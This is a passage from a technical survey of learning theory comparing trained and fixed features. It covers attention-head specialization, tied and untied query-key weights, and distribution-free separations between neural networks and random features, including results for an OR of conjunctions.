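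The output layer also matters in practice. For parities of three bits, a model with three heads and a fixed output that multiplies their results converged quickly at both 40 and 100 bits. When the output was a trainable network, the model converged at 100 bits only with the largest of three embedding sizes. Part of the success with the fixed output therefore comes from the built-in multiplication.

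### Tied and untied query-key weights

So far, each head has compared tokens along one or a few directions, but in real transformers the rank of the product of the query and key matrices often grows with the embedding dimension d. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, analyse online SGD in this case. The labels come from a "teacher" with its own attention matrix S, which the model has to recover from scores of the form xᵢᵀSxⱼ/√d. Since S has d² entries, a natural scale for the number of samples is of order d², or about a million at d = 1,000.

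The paper compares three ways of training S, all of them forms of trained attention:

- Direct training changes the entries of S themselves.
- Tied weights set S = WWᵀ, so queries and keys use the same matrix.
- Untied weights set S = UVᵀ, with separate matrices for queries and keys, as in a standard transformer.

Direct training has the same difficulty as online SGD on a single-index model. If the function applied to the scores has no linear part, the model makes no progress on the scale of d² log d samples.

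Tied weights avoid this because WWᵀ always has a positive trace. For a single token, the student's and the teacher's scores both contain a positive multiple of ‖x‖², so they are correlated from the start. If W is a square Gaussian matrix for both, the correlation ρ is 1/2. A degree-k component of the function then contributes a pull proportional to ρ^(k−1), which for k = 3 is 1/4 and doesn't shrink as d grows. Xu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this is enough for weak recovery from order d² log d samples, or about 7 million at d = 1,000. They measure progress after removing the multiples of the identity from both matrices, so the initial correlation doesn't count. The mechanism requires the teacher's matrix to have a positive trace too.

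For untied weights, training has a fast and a slow phase. Within about d log d samples, or 7,000 at d = 1,000, the average score of the student settles at a new value while its overlap with the teacher stays near zero. The overlap can change only over d² log d samples. For a single token and squared error, the student escapes on that scale if

E[σ′(Z)] · E[σ*′(Z*)] ≠ 0,

where σ and σ* are the functions that the student and the teacher apply to their scores Z and Z*. The fast phase can make the first factor nonzero by shifting the average of Z. It can't affect the second, because the teacher is fixed. If σ* is He₂, for example, its derivative is proportional to Z*, so a teacher whose average score is zero leaves the student stuck on this scale.

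The simulations used a single token and the functions He₁, He₂ and He₃. At d = 400, the student learned all three functions with tied weights but only the linear one with direct training. With untied weights at d = 800, it learned the linear function quickly and took longer with each higher degree. Xu and colleagues do not determine how many samples the slow cases need. They also give no count for frozen attention, so the result shows how the choice of trained weights affects learning, but not how many samples training them saves.

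### When heads specialize

When a layer has several heads, training also has to give them different tasks. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study how much data this takes in *Attention Head Specialization*. In their model, one of L tokens, at a random position, contains a signal, and the layer has to return that token. The signal is a random combination of a few hidden directions, called features, whose strengths νf may differ. Each of the H heads has one trained vector that scores the tokens, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. The number of sequences n is proportional to d, and training minimizes squared error plus a penalty λ on the weights.

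In one version of the task, the first feature always has the same sign and the second flips at random. With little data, both heads learn only the first feature and attend to the same tokens. Above a critical value of n/d, one head turns towards the positive version of the second feature and the other towards the negative version. The test error has a kink at this value. If the penalty is weak, the heads can become different below this value by fitting noise in the training set. This doesn't help them find the second feature, so different attention patterns are not evidence of useful specialization.

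In another version, every feature has a random Gaussian coefficient with variance νf. Catteau and colleagues find a sequence of thresholds, at which the heads pick up the features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. For a strong penalty, the first threshold is n/d = λ/C, where C measures how steeply the average loss falls when the heads begin to align with the strongest feature. Expanding the loss for small weights and an even number of heads gives

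C = ν₁(L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³).

With five tokens, four heads and ν₁ = 5, C is 0.12 and the threshold is about 8.3λ. Doubling ν₁ halves the number of sequences needed. In online training, the time until the first specialization is proportional to 1/C, with the same C. A sudden drop in the loss during training can thus have the same cause as a threshold in dataset size.

The thresholds depend on the replica method and an unproved symmetry assumption. Gradient-based training from random starting weights, with dimensions of 2,000 to 6,000, produced errors and overlaps that agreed with the predictions. The best possible learner needs fewer samples than this attention layer to detect the features. Catteau and colleagues don't compare the layer with frozen heads.

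They also trained a small BERT model from scratch on text datasets of different sizes, with five runs per size. To measure specialization, they checked how often the best head's attention linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as an object to its verb. Over a narrow range of dataset sizes, this score rose sharply and the validation error changed abruptly. The runs also differed most from each other in that range, as one would expect near a threshold. However, experiments at a single model size can't establish a true phase transition.

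## Whether the advantage holds for every input distribution, 2025–2026

Nearly every comparison between trained and fixed features, from single neurons to attention layers, assumes a particular input distribution, such as Gaussian vectors or uniformly random bits. The assumption is used to prove the network's guarantee, the lower bound for fixed features, or both. In 2025 and 2026, theorists asked whether the advantage holds without it, and looked for a class of functions that a network learns efficiently under every input distribution but that no moderate number of fixed features can represent. A theorem from October 2026 gives such a class, but it compares running time with the number of features, and the network's advantage appears only for enormous inputs.

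### How the inputs can reveal the features

Daniely and Malach's network could learn parities because half of the inputs made the relevant bits correlate with the label. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same dependence on the inputs in a simple model of images. Each input contains some of D possible patterns, and the label depends on how many of k relevant patterns are present. If the relevant patterns correlate with the label, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent reaches a small error with polynomially many hidden units. To do as well on every problem of this kind, a linear model on fixed features needs either the number of features or the size of its weights to be exponential in k. But if all patterns appear independently with probability 1/2, no statistical query (SQ) algorithm of polynomial complexity does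 noticeably better than guessing, so the network loses its advantage.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, use this dependence to make a hard target easy to learn. They train on inputs chosen for that purpose and test on inputs from a different distribution. For parities among d bits, half of the training inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/d, so its average is μ = 1 − 2/d.

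In the biased half, multiplying a parity of k bits by one of those bits leaves a product of k − 1 bits, with average μ^(k−1), while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, with average μ^(k+1). These averages differ by order 1/d, which the learner can detect with about d² log d samples, even if some labels are wrong. Once the learner has found the relevant bits, its parity is correct on every input, including the uniformly random ones. The target is unchanged, so it is easy to learn only because of the training distribution.

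### Mini-batch SGD under every distribution

A method learns a class of functions distribution-free if it reaches a small error for every target in the class and every input distribution. The analyst must choose the network, the step size and the number of steps without knowing the target or the distribution.

A 2021 result gave reason to suspect that this requirement would remove the advantage of trained networks. Malach and colleagues had shown that, under certain conditions, gradient descent succeeds only if a related tangent kernel does slightly better than guessing. Boosting works when a method can do slightly better than guessing under every distribution. It repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the current predictor gets wrong, finds a predictor that is slightly useful under the new weights, and adds it to a weighted vote. After enough rounds, the vote is accurate.

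Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, state a theorem of this kind for functions with labels +1 and −1. It makes the following assumptions:

- The model has p parameters, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1.
- Mini-batch SGD takes T steps. It clips each example's gradient entries to the range from −1 to 1, averages them over the batch, and rounds the averages to multiples of c.
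- The batch size is at least of order log(Tp)/c².
- For every target in the class and every input distribution, the expected value of half the squared error is at most 1/10.

The conclusion concerns a target drawn at random from the class under any probability distribution (the prior). For any small constants ε and δ, there is a way to draw N random features, with N polynomial in Tp/c², such that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the target. For every input distribution, the best linear classifier on the features misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the inputs, on average over the draw of the features.

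The features may depend on the class and the prior but not on the target, and a fraction δ of the targets may be exceptions. Karchmer and Malach call the smallest such N the average probabilistic dimension complexity.

Karchmer and Malach prefer to read the theorem as a limit on networks trained by SGD. Random features can represent only limited classes of functions, so a network that must work for every input distribution is limited too. They think this explains why assumptions about the data matter so much for the success of gradient descent. The theorem can also be read as a positive result, in which random features could replace these networks.

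The theorem depends on the rounding of gradients. If c is smaller than 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, SGD on a specially built network can simulate any efficient distribution-free learning algorithm. One example is Gaussian elimination, which learns parities, a class that needs exponentially many fixed features. With b = 1,000 and Tp = 10¹², the theorem requires c to be at least about 0.17, ignoring constants, while the simulation requires c below 0.000125.

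### From SGD to random features in four steps

The proof uses two intermediate quantities, the number of statistical queries and the SQ dimension. The SQ dimension is the largest s for which some input distribution makes s functions in the class nearly uncorrelated, meaning that no two have a correlation above 1/s.

1. Each gradient entry is an average over the data, so SGD with T steps and p parameters is equivalent to an SQ algorithm with Tp queries and a tolerance of c/8.
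2. An SQ algorithm has difficulty telling many uncorrelated functions apart. By a theorem from 1994, one that makes q queries of tolerance τ and beats guessing under every distribution must have q > (sτ² − 1)/2. The SQ dimension is therefore at most of order Tp/c².
3. If s is small, two functions f and g drawn independently from the prior tend to correlate. For any input distribution, the average of E[f(x)g(x)]² over both draws is at least of order 1/s⁸. A random member of the class, with its sign flipped if necessary, is therefore a slightly useful predictor of the target with a probability of order 1/s⁸.
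4. Boosting needs about s¹⁶ such predictors, and finding each one takes about s⁸ draws. This gives about s²⁴ random features.

The output weights can absorb the signs, so the random features are random members of the class. The bound is polynomial but very loose, since even an SQ dimension of 10 gives 10²⁴ features.

The published proof also doesn't fully justify the fourth step. For any one input distribution, the third step covers all but a small share of the targets. But boosting uses distributions that depend on the target, and the targets the third step misses could be different for each distribution.

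Suppose each function in a class is +1 on its own random 1% of the inputs and −1 elsewhere. Under uniform inputs, any two of these functions have a correlation of about 0.96. But if a distribution puts half of its weight on the 1% where a certain target is +1 and spreads the other half over the remaining inputs, a random member of the class has a correlation of about zero with the target. The argument for a fixed distribution therefore doesn't automatically prove the theorem's claim, which covers all distributions at once.

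### Dimension complexity and the open problem

An older measure is stricter about what the features must do. The dimension complexity of a class is the smallest N for which a single list of N features φ(x) allows every function h in the class to be written exactly as

h(x) = sign(⟨w, φ(x)⟩) for all inputs x,

with weights w that may depend on h. The definition allows no errors and no exceptional targets, and it doesn't involve an input distribution. If the dimension complexity is small and the features are easy to compute, then a linear method learns the class under every distribution.

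In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed the converse as an open problem at COLT, the main conference on learning theory. One part of the problem concerns SQ algorithms and the other concerns SGD on a neural network.

In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state a two-part question about algorithms that learn a class under every distribution to an expected error of at most some ε below 1/4. If the algorithm is an SQ algorithm with q queries of tolerance τ, is the dimension complexity of the class at most a constant times q/τ²? If it is SGD with T steps on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS?

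VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, proved special cases before anyone had settled the general question. One concerns targets that satisfy h(−x) = −h(x) and two-layer ReLU networks without offsets. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) for such a network f is linear in x, however long the network trains. If the network learns the class under every distribution with an error below 1/(2(n + 1)) on n input bits, the n bits themselves are enough features. A restricted architecture can therefore remove the advantage completely, but the restrictions in this case are severe.

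### An OR of conjunctions

Patel (2026) answered the question for SQ algorithms in September 2026, in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. The paper divides n = m³ input bits into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has one conjunction, which is true when certain bits of the block have certain values. The label is +1 if at least one of the m conjunctions is true, and −1 otherwise. With m = 10, there are 1,000 bits in ten blocks of 100. The learner knows the blocks but not the conjunctions.

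The lower bound on dimension complexity comes from a 2010 theorem by Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov. It concerns a table of label signs, with a row for each input and a column for each of certain functions in the class. If N features represent every function exactly, the numbers ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ form a table with the same signs and rank at most N. Razborov and Sherstov proved that every table with this sign pattern has rank at least 2^Ω(m), where Ω(m) means at least a constant times m. The dimension complexity is therefore 2^Ω(m), or 2^Ω(n^(1/3)).

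For the upper bound, Patel first finds a predictor that is slightly better than guessing:

1. If one label is noticeably more common than the other, a constant prediction is enough.
2. Otherwise, nearly half of the inputs have the label +1. Each of these makes at least one of the m conjunctions true, so some conjunction is true with probability at least 1/(3m).
3. That conjunction is never true when the label is −1. Predicting +1 exactly when it is true is therefore correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m), which is 52% for m = 10.

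A 2025 algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Lisheng Ren finds a predictor nearly as good as the best conjunction, even when no conjunction fits the labels perfectly. It needs 2^Õ(m^(2/3)) queries on a block of m² bits, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Patel runs it on each block and keeps the best result. Because this works under every distribution, boosting can reduce the error to 1%. The full procedure needs 2^Õ(n^(2/9)) queries with a tolerance of 2^(−Õ(n^(2/9))).

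Since 2/9 is smaller than 1/3, the dimension complexity eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of queries. Applying the same construction to only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n bits gives a class that an SQ algorithm learns with polynomially many queries, although the class's dimension complexity grows faster than any polynomial in n.

### A training step that makes neurons count

Patel's algorithm isn't a neural network, but in October 2026 Barzilai proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network learns the same class. The network has a separate group of J hidden units for each block. Each unit receives the m² bits of its block, written as 0 or 1, and their negations. These 2m² values are called literals, and exactly m² of them equal 1 for any input.

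Training has two stages. The first is a single step on the hidden layer, computed from a batch of examples, with random noise added to every unit's offset separately for each example. The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight and offset moves by exactly one or not at all. In the second stage, SGD trains the output weights while the hidden layer stays frozen. This procedure resembles the one-step protocol for Gaussian inputs but produces very different features.

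The noise makes different units respond to different examples. By chance, some unit with a positive output weight is active on a small set U of examples with the label +1, and inactive on the rest of the batch. Only the examples in U then affect its gradient. The step adds one to the weight of every literal that equals 1 in at least one example of U, and leaves the other weights alone. Let Z be the set of literals that equal 0 in all the examples of U. Because exactly m² literals equal 1 on any input, the unit's total input becomes

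a constant − (the number of literals in Z that equal 1) + a small random term.

The unit now counts how many literals in Z are true of its input. For example, suppose a block has four bits, the conjunction is "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0", and U contains two examples that satisfy it, 1011 and 1001. The only literals that neither example satisfies are "not x₁", x₂ and "not x₄", so these three make up Z. The first two are the literals that violate the conjunction. The third is in Z only because x₄ happened to be 1 in both examples. The count is 0 on the input 1011 and 2 on 0111, which violates both conditions. It is 1 on 1010, although 1010 satisfies the conjunction.

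Every example that satisfies the conjunction has all the violating literals at zero, so Z always contains them. To limit the number of unrelated literals in Z, Barzilai chooses U by a greedy rule. U starts empty, so Z contains all 2m² literals. If some example in the batch satisfies the conjunction but has a count above a cutoff r, the rule adds it to U, which removes at least r + 1 literals from Z. This can happen at most 2m²/(r + 1) times. Afterwards, every example in the batch that satisfies the conjunction has a count of at most r, and if the batch is large enough, so do almost all new inputs that satisfy it. The argument works for any input distribution. The algorithm does not have to make this selection, because the hidden layer is wide enough to contain units with the right set U by chance.

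The conjunction can still be false when the count is small, so the output layer multiplies the learned cutoff by a polynomial that equals 1 when no violating literal is present and is close to zero when between 1 and r are. It can build this polynomial because the small random term in each counter comes from the initial weights, which act as ordinary random features.

The choice of r balances two costs. Finding units with the right U by chance requires a width whose logarithm is about m²/r, while the polynomial requires one whose logarithm is about √r. With r = m^(4/3), both are m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For an error of at most ε, the number of parameters P and the number of samples n then satisfy

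P·n ≤ exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

Training takes on the order of P·n operations, and the dimension complexity is at least 2^Ω(m). Therefore, for a running time of at most R, there are classes whose dimension complexity grows faster than any fixed power of R.

Barzilai presents this as a negative answer to the open problem for natural network training. But the version restated in *VALG* concerns plain SGD on a fully connected network. Barzilai's network has the blocks built into its connections, is trained one layer at a time, and needs the injected noise. It is still open whether ordinary SGD without the noise can achieve a similar separation.

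### Exact representation and approximation

These results are compatible with Karchmer and Malach's theorem because the theorem requires the features only to approximate most targets, whereas dimension complexity requires them to represent every target exactly. The theorem would give a number of random features far below 2^Ω(m) for large m, because Patel's SQ algorithm limits the SQ dimension of the class to 2^Õ(m^(2/3)), and raising this to the 24th power only multiplies the exponent by a constant. As Karchmer and Malach point out, Kamath and colleagues had already found a class on n bits in 2020 that takes many more features to represent exactly than to approximate. For this class, exact representation takes 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) features, while on the order of n⁴/ε random features reach an error of ε for every target.

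For the OR of conjunctions, a standard construction from circuit complexity shows that approximation is much cheaper than exact representation, without relying on Karchmer and Malach's proof. To compute the OR of several values, each 0 or 1, proceed as follows:

1. Draw random subsets that keep all the values, about half of them, about a quarter, and so on.
2. Add up the values in each subset. If all the values are zero, every sum is zero. If at least one value is 1, there is a good chance that some subset contains exactly one 1, so that its sum is 1.
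3. Multiply the numbers (1 − sum) over all the subsets. The product is 1 if all the values are zero, and 0 if any sum is 1.

This is a polynomial of logarithmic degree, and repeating the draw makes an error unlikely on any given input. The same method handles the conjunctions, because an AND is the negation of an OR of negated values. So for every target in the class and every input distribution, some polynomial whose degree is a power of log m is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

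Products of that many input bits form a list of features that does not depend on the target or the distribution. For large m, the list is much shorter than 2^(m^(2/3)). The separation therefore relies on an uneven comparison, because the network only has to approximate each target while the linear model has to represent it exactly. Training a linear model on these features may still be slow, because no linear classifier on them is guaranteed to fit the data perfectly, and finding the best imperfect one can be computationally hard.

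### Samples and scale

None of these theorems gives a lower bound on the number of samples a fixed-feature method needs. With unlimited computation, a linear classifier needs a number of samples roughly proportional to its number of features. For large m, the polynomial features could therefore reach a small error with fewer samples than Barzilai's guarantee requires for the network.

A direct search needs even fewer samples. Each bit can appear unchanged in its block's conjunction, appear negated, or be absent, so the class has at most 3^(m³) functions. About 1.1m³/ε samples are enough to find a good one, ignoring a term that depends on the probability of failure. For 1,000 bits and ε = 1/4, this is about 4,400 samples. The network's guarantee allows a number of samples exponential in about m^(2/3), because the proof needs a very wide hidden layer and enough SGD steps to train all its output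 weights. The separation is in computation, while most of the earlier kernel bounds are on the number of samples.

The advantage also appears only at very large sizes. If every unspecified constant is one and ε = 1/4, then for m = 10 the bound on the network's training time is about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, while the lower bound on the number of features is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The network's bound, exp(m^(2/3) ln²(4m)), falls below exp(m) only when m exceeds about 48 million, and below 2^m only when m exceeds about 233 million. Even at m = 48 million, an input has about 10²³ bits.

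The constants in the proof are much larger than one. Barzilai uses a constant of at least 960, whose cube appears in the exponent of the network's width. With that value, the width alone exceeds exp(m) unless m is above 10³⁸.
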